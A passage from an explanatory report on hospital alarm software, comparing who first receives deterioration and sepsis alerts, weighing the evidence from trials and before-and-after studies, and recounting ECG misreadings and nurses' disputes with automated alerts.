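The mortality alert also doesn't fit the pattern. It gave the doctor less information than any of the kidney messages, yet it is the only alarm in the table with evidence of fewer deaths. Perhaps a vague warning works well when it brings an experienced doctor to the bedside with an open mind, whereas "acute kidney injury" prompts doctors to give intravenous fluids. Or perhaps the effect in the Taiwanese trial will prove smaller when the trial is repeated, as often happens with surprising results from single trials.

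Who should receive an alarm is harder to determine. The mortality alert went to one responsible clinician and the US kidney pop-up went to everyone. Comparing them gives only weak support for a single named recipient, because the trials also differed in disease, software and country, and those differences may explain the results. The kidney action team trial is more informative because it sent much the same kind of alarm to experts first. The experts still had to persuade the ward doctors with a note, and usually failed.

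None of these trials tested software that recommends ICU admission for a patient no doctor has examined, as the 71-year-old's report does. In the trial that best supports the report, doctors received a warning and chose the response themselves. To copy that trial, a hospital would keep "High risk", send it to the attending surgeon's phone and delete "Recommend ICU admission".

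## Hospital deployments compared by who receives the alarm first

Hospitals also run alarms for patients who are getting worse for any reason. These resemble the line on the 71-year-old's report more closely than the kidney alarms do, because both warn that a patient is in danger without naming a cause. Several US health systems have published results from such alarms. Their scores are broadly similar, but the alarms go to different people: a rapid response team at one system, an off-site nurse at another, and the patient's own nurse and doctor at others.

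### How a deterioration score works

A deterioration score uses routine entries in a patient's record to estimate the risk that the patient will soon become critically ill. The Epic Deterioration Index, from the company behind the sepsis model discussed earlier, is the most frequently used, according to The Hospitalist. It runs from 0 to 100 and uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. The formula weights each measurement, adds up the results and converts the total into the risk of a rapid response call, an ICU transfer, a cardiac arrest or death. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes.

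Staff decide whether to call a rapid response team or transfer a patient to the ICU, so the index partly predicts what clinicians will do. A patient may score highly because doctors usually call for help with similar patients.

A score that updates every 15 minutes could set off 96 alarms a day, so hospitals need a suppression rule, which blocks repeat alarms about the same patient for a set time. DIHI, Duke University's institute for health innovation, describes such a rule in its software, which updates a patient's risk every 20 minutes, pages staff if the risk is above the threshold, and then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. This cuts the maximum number of pages about one patient from 72 a day to four. But if the patient gets much worse in the second hour, the software sends no new page, so whoever received the first one has to keep watching.

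### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The simplest way to evaluate an alarm is to compare deaths before and after the hospital switches it on. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) note in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that most earlier studies did this, and that other events in the same period may have strongly distorted the results.

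Staff training is the most obvious of these. As with the kidney alerts, the alarm's apparent benefit includes the effects of training and any extra staff.

Death rates also drift over the years as treatments and staffing change, which researchers call a secular trend. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of a rapid response system in 292 Australian hospitals. Mortality was already falling before the system was introduced and continued to fall afterward, with some additional improvement among low-risk patients. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all of the improvement would have appeared to come from the system.

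Regression to the mean can also make an alarm look effective when it isn't. A more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually bad one, so if a hospital buys an alarm because unusually many ward patients died last winter, fewer will probably die next winter even if the alarm does nothing. The same applies to individual patients. The alarm sounds when a patient's score is unusually high, so the next few scores will tend to be lower even if nobody visits the patient.

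The new program can change which patients researchers count as high-risk. If training leads nurses to measure vital signs more often, they will record brief spikes they would otherwise have missed, and more patients who are only mildly ill will cross the threshold. The death rate among "high-risk" patients will then fall even though the same number of people die.

Researchers can check for these problems by looking at patients who should not have benefited from the alarm. If the alarm sounds at a score of 60, patients whose scores peak in the high 50s make a good comparison group. They are nearly as ill and are treated by the same newly trained staff, but they don't set off the alarm. If deaths fall just as much among them, the alarm probably didn't cause the drop.

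A comparison group from the same months is better still. Kaiser Permanente staggered its rollout across hospitals, so researchers could compare those that had the alarm with those still waiting for it. Researchers at Stanford compared patients on either side of an alarm threshold, and teams in St. Louis and elsewhere ran randomized trials. The main figures from RWJBarnabas Health and for a sepsis alarm called COMPOSER come from before-and-after comparisons and deserve the most caution.

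### Calling the rapid response team directly

RWJBarnabas Health, a large hospital group in New Jersey, divides the Epic index into three tiers. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that scores up to 30 are green, 31 to 59 are yellow, and 60 or more are red. When a patient's score turns red, the software automatically texts the rapid response team with the main reason for the alarm, so nobody at the bedside decides whether to call.

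The group considered sending the alarm to the attending physician or the bedside nurse, but chose the team to reduce administrative work and avoid delays. In the constructed case, the surgeon may be operating until evening, and the nurse would still have to find a doctor. According to AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, the team consists of a nurse and either a physician or an advanced practice provider. It can therefore probably start treatment itself.

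Because this route bypasses the people who know the patient, the team may arrive without knowing that the 71-year-old's blood pressure is always low, or that she has said she doesn't want a breathing machine. The surgeon is still responsible for her care but could learn of the visit only afterward. A hospital that uses this route would need to make sure the team also calls the responsible clinician.

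Thomas Nahass and colleagues published an evaluation of the system in *NEJM AI*. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). In-hospital mortality fell from 23.1 percent before the alarm was introduced to 18.6 percent afterward. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3 to 37.5 percent, but ICU transfers did not increase significantly.

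The fall of 4.5 points probably overstates the improvement, because the later patients differed from the earlier ones. After adjusting for risk, the odds of death were 18 percent lower (an odds ratio of 0.82). That reduction would lower the original death rate of 23.1 percent to about 19.8 percent, an improvement of about 3.3 points, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients.

Even that seems too large for the team's extra visits alone to explain. There were about 12 more activations per 100 high-risk stays, so more than one in four of them would have had to save a life. The team may also have visited some patients sooner than it otherwise would have. But other changes probably contributed too, and the researchers credit staff education, greater awareness and alerts in the record system as well as the text messages. AONL adds that RWJBarnabas introduced a sepsis alert and a process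 for reviewing deaths, either of which could have lowered mortality.

A notification also does not always lead to an activation. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the system as automatically activating the team, but more than six in ten high-risk stays had no activation even after the alarm went live. Team members presumably read many of the messages and decided that a formal call was unnecessary. They may well have been right, but part of the clinical review then takes place on a phone, where it is harder to check later.

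*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) also tested sending alerts to the rapid response team, with less encouraging results. The trial included 571 patients on eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. The software sent the team alerts about some patients and hid the alerts about the others. ICU transfer rates were almost equal, at 17.8 percent with the alerts and 18.2 percent without. Escobar and colleagues note that deaths in hospital did not change either, though patients whose alerts reached the team went home sooner.

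This trial was too small for its result to contradict the one from New Jersey. Researchers would need about 2,500 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 23.1 to 18.6 percent. But the trial's result does mean that the best evidence for calling the team directly comes from the weaker design.

A nonrandomized study at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York compared units that received alerts with units where the software generated alerts but did not send them. The alerts went to the patient's nurses and physicians or to a rapid response team of intensive care physicians. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that, among 2,740 patients on four units, those on units that received alerts were 43 percent more likely to have their care escalated, more likely to receive drugs that support the heart and circulation, and less likely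 to die within 30 days. The hospital stopped the study early because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

"Real-Time Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care" reported more escalation in the units with live alerts, despite the aim stated in its title. The additional escalation may have been appropriate, since fewer patients died in those units. But four units are too few to rule out that the ones with live alerts were better at looking after sick patients.

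Mount Sinai has since dropped the threshold on its step-down units, which care for patients between ward and ICU level. Each day, intensive care physicians visit the 15 patients with the highest scores and advise the doctors and nurses in charge. Unlike a threshold, this makes the workload predictable. When many patients are seriously ill, though, the sixteenth may be nearly as ill as the fifteenth, and someone who deteriorates overnight still needs another way to get help. The hospital also uses the physicians' assessments as the correct answers when it retrains the model. That may improve its ranking of the patients the physicians visit, but it provides little information about patients the model wrongly left off the list.

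### A remote nurse reviews first

Kaiser Permanente, an insurer and hospital operator, put a person between the software and the ward. Its program in Northern California calculates the risk that a patient will need an unplanned ICU transfer or die on the ward within 12 hours. Escobar and colleagues describe the steps from alert to bedside:

1. The software updates the score of every eligible ward patient each hour. Ward staff don't see it.
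2. When the risk reaches 8 percent, a specially trained nurse at a remote site reads the patient's chart.
3. The remote nurse contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital.
4. The rapid response nurse carries out a structured assessment of the patient and contacts the patient's physician.
5. The physician can start a rescue protocol, which may include an ICU transfer, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.
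6. The remote nurse continues to follow the patient and checks that staff complete the program's steps.

Kaiser hid the scores from ward staff to reduce alert fatigue. At its alert threshold, the model produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or about ten a day in a hospital with 350 ward patients. A patient whose score barely crosses the threshold has roughly an 8 percent chance of deteriorating within 12 hours.

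The 12-hour warning leaves time for the extra steps. A chart review of several minutes uses little of that time, and nobody has to rush to the bedside. The same arrangement would be a poor choice for a suspected heart attack, where every minute before treatment matters. It also can't help the patients the model misses, who at this threshold are about half of those who deteriorate.

Kaiser introduced the program at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospitalizations in which a patient crossed the threshold at a hospital with the program to 28,462 at hospitals without it. For the second group, they calculated afterward when an alert would have sounded. Within 30 days, 15.8 percent of the first group and 20.4 percent of the second had died. After adjusting for illness, other patient characteristics and trends over time, they estimated a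 difference of 3.8 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 26 flagged hospitalizations.

They also examined patients who never reached the threshold and so should have gained little from the alerts. The table shows the risk with the program relative to the risk without it.

| Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Patients who reached the threshold | Patients who did not |
|---|---|---|
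| Death within 30 days | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| ICU admission within 30 days | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99) |

Deaths fell mostly among the flagged patients, as one would expect if the program caused the fall, but a general improvement in care could also have helped the sickest patients most. ICU admissions fell by a similar amount among flagged and unflagged patients. A wider change, such as a stricter policy on ICU beds, could explain much of that fall, so these results don't establish that the alerts reduced ICU use.

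The results also show that the extra attention to flagged patients did not lead to noticeably more deaths among other patients. This was a reasonable concern, since a rapid response nurse assessing one patient can't be with another.

It is still unclear what the staff did differently. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in treatments, in how often staff measured vital signs, or in changes to resuscitation instructions. Patients in the program were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but that does not explain why fewer of them died. The researchers could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture as the cause. They also could not determine exactly when clinicians acted after an alert, so a well-timed visit might have helped without showing up clearly in the data.

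Copying Kaiser's program would be expensive for a small hospital, because Kaiser spread the cost of its remote nurses across 21 hospitals, including two pilot sites. Its rapid response nurses worked around the clock and had no regular patients, so they were free to answer alerts. A rapid response nurse who also has six patients to look after could easily be slow to answer the same alert.

### The bedside nurse and physician together

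The most carefully measured result for the Epic index comes from Stanford, where the alarm went to the people already caring for the patient. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers four general medical units where an alert started a shared procedure for the nurse and the physician.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. Patients one point apart are almost equally sick, but only those above the threshold set off the alert. A jump in outcomes at the threshold is therefore good evidence that the alert, or the response to it, made the difference. The design also avoids most of the problems of a before-and-after study, because both groups are in the same units during the same period.

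Of 9,938 patients admitted, 963 were close enough to the threshold for the main analysis. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, an ICU transfer or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The true benefit could be as large as one patient in five or as small as one in 125. This estimate applies only to borderline patients. Those with very high scores might benefit more because they are sicker, or less because their doctors already know they are sick.

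Rapid response calls would fall if staff treated patients early enough to make the calls unnecessary, or if the nurse and physician handled a sick patient themselves when they should have called for help. The combined figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it excludes deaths that weren't preceded by an escalation.

The number of rapid response calls is even harder to compare between hospitals when the alarm goes to different people. In New Jersey, the alarm went to the rapid response team, and more team activations were part of the plan. At Stanford, it went to the patient's own nurse and physician, and researchers counted fewer escalations as the benefit. A hospital that judged both systems by the number of rapid response calls would reach opposite conclusions about the same index.

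CONCERN, a different system for nurses and physicians, estimates a patient's risk from how closely nurses are watching the patient. An experienced nurse may sense trouble before the blood pressure drops, and so check the patient more often and add comments to the record. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which describes the method, notes that colleagues rarely look at this documentation. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the software calculates an hourly risk score from the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments, and the whole care team can see the score.

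Researchers tested CONCERN in 74 hospital units at two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. They randomized whole units because a nurse who saw scores for some patients might start treating the others differently. NEJM Clinician reports that 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital on units with the system and 0.95 percent on units without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients.

This is the strongest evidence that a general deterioration alarm can save lives, though a fall of about 42 percent in the death rate is surprisingly large. With 74 units, one group could have sicker patients or better staff by chance, however many patients were admitted. The crude percentages are not adjusted for such differences.

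The CONCERN trial also found a 24.9 percent higher rate of unplanned ICU transfers on units with the system. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* attributes this to staff recognizing danger and escalating care in time. That explanation is plausible, given the fall in deaths, but it conflicts with the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, which had listed unplanned ICU transfers among the bad outcomes the system was supposed to reduce. The trial can't show which of the additional transfers helped.

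CU Anschutz also quotes one of the researchers, who describes a 12 percent increase in the number of people who left the hospital alive. The increase can't have been that large, because more than 99 percent of patients on the comparison units survived, and saving the rest would have raised the number by only about 1 percent. The figure may instead describe how quickly patients went home alive, since stays were shorter with the system.

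More ICU transfers require more beds, so Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial enthusiastically for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to increase ICU capacity before they introduce the system. Otherwise, the benefit could be smaller than in the trial, because staff would recognize sick patients sooner but have nowhere to send them.

CONCERN also depends on the habits of the nurses who use it. On a short-staffed night, nurses may check everyone less often, so the score of a patient in danger could stay low. A high score could also lead a nurse to check more often, which could push the score higher.

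Bedside staff do not always use the scores they are shown. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues of an automated National Early Warning Score, a standard tally of vital signs. The score changed neither ICU admissions nor in-hospital deaths, and frontline nurses largely ignored it.

### Sepsis alarms and the value of a quick response

Sepsis alarms raise the same question of who should receive them first, but the next step is clearer. Staff take cultures and, if infection is likely, give antibiotics. At Duke University Hospital, a system called Sepsis Watch checks every five minutes whether emergency patients meet the criteria for sepsis. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that an average of 14 patients a day met them during a six-month pilot. With that many patients, a hospital has reason to plan who will do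 the work.

The University of California San Diego sent alerts from COMPOSER, its deep-learning sepsis model, to nurses first. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 adults with sepsis at two emergency departments before and after these alerts began. A nurse is usually close to the patient and can recheck vital signs at once, but normally needs a doctor's order to give antibiotics, so the alert helps only if the doctor responds too.

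The study ran from January 2021 to April 2023. It began during a severe wave of COVID-19 in California, when hospitals were crowded and many patients had an infection that antibiotics do not treat. Survival might therefore have improved over those two years even without an alarm.

Counting only patients with sepsis can also mislead, because an alarm can lead doctors to recognize sepsis in milder cases that they would once have recorded as a simple infection. Adding these cases lowers the death rate among patients with sepsis, even if the alarm saves nobody. The problem is greatest when the definition of sepsis includes whether clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alarm can easily change.

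TREWS, a sepsis alarm from Johns Hopkins University, prompts a clinician to evaluate the patient and confirm or dismiss the alarm. Patients whose clinicians confirmed the alarm quickly had better outcomes than those whose clinicians confirmed it later or never. The two groups probably differed from the start, so this comparison does not establish that quick confirmation saves lives.

An invented example shows how large an effect such differences can have. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with an obvious infection die, and 20 of 100 patients with a confusing illness die. Clinicians promptly confirm the alarm for 80 of the obvious cases and 30 of the confusing ones, and confirmation does not affect survival.

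| Invented patients | Obvious infection | Confusing illness | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 80 | 30 | 14 | 12.7% |
| Late or no confirmation | 20 | 70 | 16 | 17.8% |

Prompt confirmation appears to lower the death rate by 5 points, although in this example it has no effect. Researchers can adjust for age, vital signs and other illnesses, but a record doesn't fully capture how puzzling a patient looked to the doctor. The ward matters as well, because a doctor with twenty patients may be slower than a doctor with four both to confirm an alarm and to treat the patient.

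Timing can add a further bias. A patient who dies an hour after the alarm may have died before anyone could confirm it, and so is counted in the late group. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so a fast response to a correct alarm very likely helps, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from confirmation.

A trial could randomize hospitals to use the alarm with or without required confirmation. It would also need to count the patients whose alarms clinicians wrongly dismissed, since requiring confirmation means a clinician can block a true alarm.

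### A tool for sending fewer patients to the ICU

Duke used a risk score for nearly the opposite purpose, to help doctors identify patients who don't need the ICU. *Electronic Health Record Integration of Predictive Analytics to Select High-Risk Stable Patients* (Kansal, Green and colleagues, 2021) focuses on a type of heart attack in which the ECG lacks the classic pattern of a fully blocked artery. About 40 percent of US patients who arrive stable with this kind of heart attack go to an ICU. They are about as ill on arrival as those who don't, which suggests that local custom largely determines who gets an ICU bed.

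The tool displays the ACTION ICU score in the emergency department's record system, with advice on where to send the patient. The score uses information available on arrival to predict death and complications that call for intensive care: cardiac arrest, shock, respiratory failure, stroke, or a heart block that requires a pacemaker. The aim is to send high-risk patients to the ICU and low-risk patients to an ordinary cardiac bed.

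This is a better basis for advice about an ICU bed than the death predictor in the Taiwanese trial. A patient who is likely to develop a dangerous heart block benefits from staff who can respond immediately. The score is still an imperfect guide to who would benefit from an ICU bed, because it counts all deaths and strokes, including those an ICU could not prevent.

The advisory also reaches doctors when they already have to choose a bed, and it doesn't call anyone new to the bedside. By contrast, nobody was considering the ICU for the 71-year-old until the line appeared.

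Such a tool could still increase ICU use if doctors accept its advice to admit high-risk patients but keep sending low-risk ones out of caution. A hospital would need to track how many low-risk patients stay out of the ICU and how many of those later need an urgent transfer. A few bad outcomes among them could quickly persuade doctors to go back to sending low-risk patients to the ICU.

### First recipients side by side

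The table compares only the general deterioration alarms. The sepsis alarms and the heart-attack tool have narrower purposes, so including them would make the comparison less fair.

| System | First recipient | Power to escalate | Workload | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team, by text message | The team assesses the patient and decides on further steps | About 12 more activations per 100 high-risk stays | Before and after, 11 hospitals | Deaths 23.1% before and 18.6% after; no significant rise in ICU transfers |
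| Barnes-Jewish | Rapid response team | The team assesses the patient | Alerts from eight units | Randomized trial, 571 patients | No change in ICU transfers or deaths |
| Mount Sinai | Nurses and physicians, or a team of ICU physicians | Ward staff or the ICU physicians | Alerts from four units; later, 15 visits a day | Live alerts compared with silent ones, not randomized | More escalation, fewer deaths |
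| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse | Ward physician, after a rapid response nurse's assessment | One new alert a day per 35 patients | Staggered rollout, 19 hospitals | Relative risk of death 0.84; fewer ICU admissions |
| Stanford | Bedside nurse and physician | Ward staff | A joint procedure after each alert | Regression discontinuity, 963 patients | Escalations 10.4 points lower at the threshold |
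| CONCERN | Nurses and physicians, who see an hourly score | Ward staff | A score to check, plus more ICU transfers | Randomized trial, 74 units | Deaths 0.55% with it and 0.95% without; ICU transfer rate 25% higher |

The death rates in the last column are not comparable. The New Jersey figures cover only high-risk patients, while the CONCERN figures cover everyone admitted to the units, most of whom were never in danger.

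Where deaths fell, ICU use did not change consistently. Unplanned transfers rose with CONCERN, stayed about level in New Jersey and fell at Kaiser. A rise or fall in ICU transfers is therefore a poor measure of an alarm's value. A visit that leads to a drug change or a conversation about the patient's wishes may matter as much as a transfer.

Other randomized trials don't settle the matter. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 of them, comparing alarms based on fixed rules or predictive models with continuous monitoring of vital signs. For predictive models, the odds of death relative to standard care were 1.22, with a 95% credible interval of 0.61 to 2.31, so the alarms might help considerably or do serious harm. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all of these comparisons as very low. Their main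 analysis of deaths has only 13,716 observations, so it can't include CONCERN's 60,000 admissions and understates the evidence in favor of alarms.

No study here isolates the choice of recipient. Yin and colleagues suggest that the response to an alarm may matter as well as the algorithm, but they grouped the trials by technology rather than by recipient. Kaiser combined remote nurses with dedicated rapid response nurses and standard procedures, and RWJBarnabas trained its staff while it set up the text messages. Any difference in results between systems could also come from the score, the threshold, the staffing or the patients.

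A hospital group with several sites could test how the choice of first recipient affects outcomes. It would keep the score, threshold and wording the same, and randomize wards so that the alarm goes first to the rapid response team on some and to the responsible clinician on others. The researchers would compare deaths, ICU transfers, unanswered alarms, and the time until someone examined the patient.

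## Incident reports and staff accounts: unreviewed escalation and unanswered alarms

Incident reports, coroners' findings and staff interviews can often show what happened between an alarm and a patient's treatment, which a hospital's death rate can't. They follow one patient or one ward step by step, so a reader can learn who saw the message, what they took it to mean, and why nobody stopped the mistake.

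These accounts are a poor guide to how often such failures happen. Staff can report only the failures they notice, and they are far more likely to report a death than a needless night in intensive care. The reports also leave out similar alarms that staff handled well. One study in this section can give rates because it began with every ECG that carried a particular printed diagnosis.

### A wrong diagnosis that reached treatment

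In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly, which raises the risk of a stroke. Doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, drugs that make clots less likely but bleeding more likely. They treat atrial flutter, a related rhythm, with the same drugs. A patient wrongly diagnosed with either condition takes on the risk of bleeding without any benefit.

Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, studied these errors at 31 primary care centers in southern Sweden. They found 988 adults whose ECG reports from the first half of 2016 mentioned either rhythm. Experts reread the recordings and judged the computer wrong in 89 cases (9 percent). It was wrong about fibrillation in 7 percent of cases and about flutter in 34 percent.

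The table follows the 89 patients through the points at which someone could have stopped the error.

| Point of review | Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Staff notice a poor recording and repeat it | Nine of the 89 ECGs had major interference |
| Primary care doctor | Compares the text with the recording | Doctors corrected 41 errors and accepted 36; no reading was available for 12 |
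| Second opinion | A cardiologist rereads the ECG | Doctors asked a cardiologist in nine cases, all of which ended with a correct diagnosis |
| Prescription | The doctor rechecks the diagnosis before starting a drug | 12 patients started an anticoagulant they did not need |
| Follow-up | A later doctor or the anticoagulation service rereads the ECG | Five of those 12 received a correct diagnosis |

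The first check does not require a specialist. In one recording, the program mistook the movement of the patient's left leg for flutter waves. More often, the errors came from extra heartbeats, which make a normal rhythm irregular. Lindow and colleagues say that several of the errors were hard to spot.

The doctors also had good reason to trust the text, because it was right 91 percent of the time. About half of the misdiagnosed patients had come for a routine visit and only 3 percent for palpitations. Many of them, like the 71-year-old in the constructed case, had given their doctor no reason to look for what the machine reported.

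The cardiologists' perfect record is encouraging, but a doctor who asks for a second opinion probably has doubts already. The 36 accepted errors are the harder problem because a doctor who believes the text has no reason to call a specialist, even though one might have caught most of them.

Hospital doctors seem to correct such errors more often. Lindow and colleagues cite two hospital studies in which doctors failed to correct 24 and 15 percent of similar errors, compared with 47 percent in the Swedish centers. The comparison is loose because the hospitals used other programs, but primary care doctors have to know a little about almost everything and can't all be expert ECG readers.

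None of the 12 patients had a recorded major bleed. This is only slightly reassuring, because zero was the most likely number anyway. At the usual rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, 12 patients treated for a whole year would have about 0.35 to 0.5 between them. The records show no correction for the other seven, and Lindow and colleagues warn that a diagnosis tends to stay with a patient and influence later care.

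Besides wrong prescriptions, the errors led doctors to send ten patients to an emergency department and refer one for cardioversion, a procedure that resets the heart's rhythm. Lindow and colleagues suggest that skilled readers at the anticoagulation service check the ECGs, since every Swedish patient who starts anticoagulants is referred there. That would catch many wrong prescriptions, but it would come too late for patients already in an emergency department.

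### False calls to the heart-attack team

When an ECG suggests a heart attack from a blocked artery, a hospital can call in its catheterization laboratory team to find the blockage and reopen the artery. If the team is called in by mistake, the patient may undergo an unnecessary invasive test.

Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on the definition. *The appropriateness of single page of activation of the cardiac catheterization laboratory* cites one study that counted every patient without a clearly responsible artery and found 14 percent. Another counted only patients with no heart-attack pattern on the ECG, no emergency procedure and no significant artery disease, and found 5.2 percent. The figure was about 10 percent at the hospital in *Impact of a Cloud-Based Care Coordination Platform* and 41.8 percent in a US registry of 1,032 call-outs described in *Artificial Intelligence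 for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*.

None of these figures measures how often wrong computer text caused a team to be called out. Doctors and paramedics also call teams out, and some conditions produce an ECG that nobody could have told apart from a heart attack at the time, so the software should not be blamed for all of these cases.

The clearest figures on the software itself show missed heart attacks rather than false alarms. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a test on 200 ambulance ECGs, half of them from patients with a heart attack. The computer missed 42 of the 100 heart attacks and raised no false alarms. The test was too small to show that false alarms are rare, because the 95% confidence interval includes false-alarm rates of up to 4%. At that rate, there would be about 40 false readings among the 1,000 emergency patients in the earlier heart-attack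 example, instead of ten.

Newer software might prevent some unnecessary calls. When researchers later tested an AI model on cases from the US registry, they found it would have reduced false call-outs from 41.8 to 7.9 percent while detecting more of the real heart attacks. Nobody acted on those readings, so it is unknown whether a doctor would have cancelled a call because the software disagreed.

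According to *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, unjustified call-outs fall when a doctor reads the ambulance ECG remotely. But physician review adds delay, and hospitals could save about eight minutes on average by letting emergency physicians call the team without routinely consulting a cardiologist.

### When nurses object to an alarm

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives the account of Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, who was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs because her kidneys could not remove it. The charge nurse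 repeated the instruction, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them instead ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure.

The software produced only a flag, which the protocol and the charge nurse turned into a treatment. A hospital could therefore remove every recommendation from its alarm text and still have the same problem. The safeguard that worked did so partly because the physician happened to be within earshot.

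Only Hart's account is public. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not replace it. *Incident 1374* in the AI Incident Database, a public register, dates from years after the event and cannot establish whether the fluids would have harmed the patient.

*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarizes a less dangerous case that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, described to The Wall Street Journal. An alert indicated that her patient had sepsis. Beebe was sure it was wrong because it did not take his leukemia into account. But she said that hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood, which carried a small risk of infection, and the test was negative.

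UC Davis replied that it recommends the protocol but does not require it. It said that nurses who disagree with an alert should use their judgment and contact the physician, and that they face discipline only for something "blatantly against standards of care."

In both accounts the nurse calls a physician, so the two are closer than they look. They differ on whether she needs permission and what happens to her if she is wrong. The written rule may matter less in practice than what nurses believe about it. Drawing blood takes a few minutes, while calling a busy doctor to argue against an alert takes courage as well as time, so many nurses would probably draw the blood.

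A duty to respond to an alarm is different from a duty to carry out the next step in the protocol. Responding means going to the patient, assessing them and reporting the findings. Hart did all of that, but the charge nurse denied him the authority to decline the treatment.

Even a duty only to respond to alerts takes up nurses' time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, who also serves on the rapid response team, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He said bedside staff must still evaluate each one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are in danger. Kaiser said that care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors the tools rigorously. A false-alarm rate of 50% would be good for this kind of alarm, and sending a nurse to check is a reasonable response,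 but giving a drug each time would not be.

UC San Diego gave its emergency nurses more discretion over sepsis alerts. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* reports that the nurse who receives an alert can decide whether the physician needs to know immediately. Each nurse has at most four patients, which leaves some time to make that judgment. The risk is that a nurse wrongly holds back a true alarm.

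How much authority staff should have to decline a recommendation depends on the treatment. A blood test after a false alert usually does little harm, while ignoring a true alert can be fatal, so making the test the default is defensible. Giving a dialysis patient a large volume of fluid by default is much harder to defend.

A survey gives some idea of how widespread the complaint is. National Nurses United, a US union, asked 1,042 nurses about such systems, and 24 percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Becker's Hospital Review reports what those nurses said about overriding it:

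| Could the nurse override the system? | Share of the 24 percent | Approximate number of nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 43 |
| Only with a physician's or supervisor's permission | 34% | 85 |
| No | 31% | 78 |

So about 16 percent of everyone surveyed reported bad advice that they could not reject on their own. The union has an interest in the answer, the question covered staffing as well as patient care, and nurses with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. Beebe is also a union representative, and she appears in the union's magazine, Scientific American and the Journal's story, so these are not three independent accounts.

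Some nurses see value in these alarms. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, said sepsis models can pick up slow changes that a person might miss (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). He worried that developers build tools without involving nurses and then hand them over as extra work. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, described the opposite problem from Beebe's, telling the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

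### Results that nobody acted on

The best-documented cases of unanswered warnings mostly involve results that people wrote. But automated messages go to the same crowded inboxes, and doctors can overlook them too.

England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch investigated one such case in HSIB's *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings*. A 76-year-old woman had a chest X-ray in an emergency department in July 2017, and doctors then treated her for a heart attack. The warning about her X-ray went through several hands:

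1. A junior doctor looked at the X-ray and saw nothing wrong.
2. Twelve days later, when she was already at home, a radiologist reported a possible lung cancer.
3. Radiology staff sent the report back to the emergency department, which had requested the X-ray.
4. An emergency consultant saw that she had been a cardiology patient. He emailed the cardiologist and wrote him a letter, with a copy to her family doctor (GP).
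5. Neither doctor received the letter. The cardiologist opened the email but could not remember reading it. He had just returned from three weeks' leave to hundreds of emails, and he was on call.
6. Almost three months later, the GP found the report while looking through her hospital tests.

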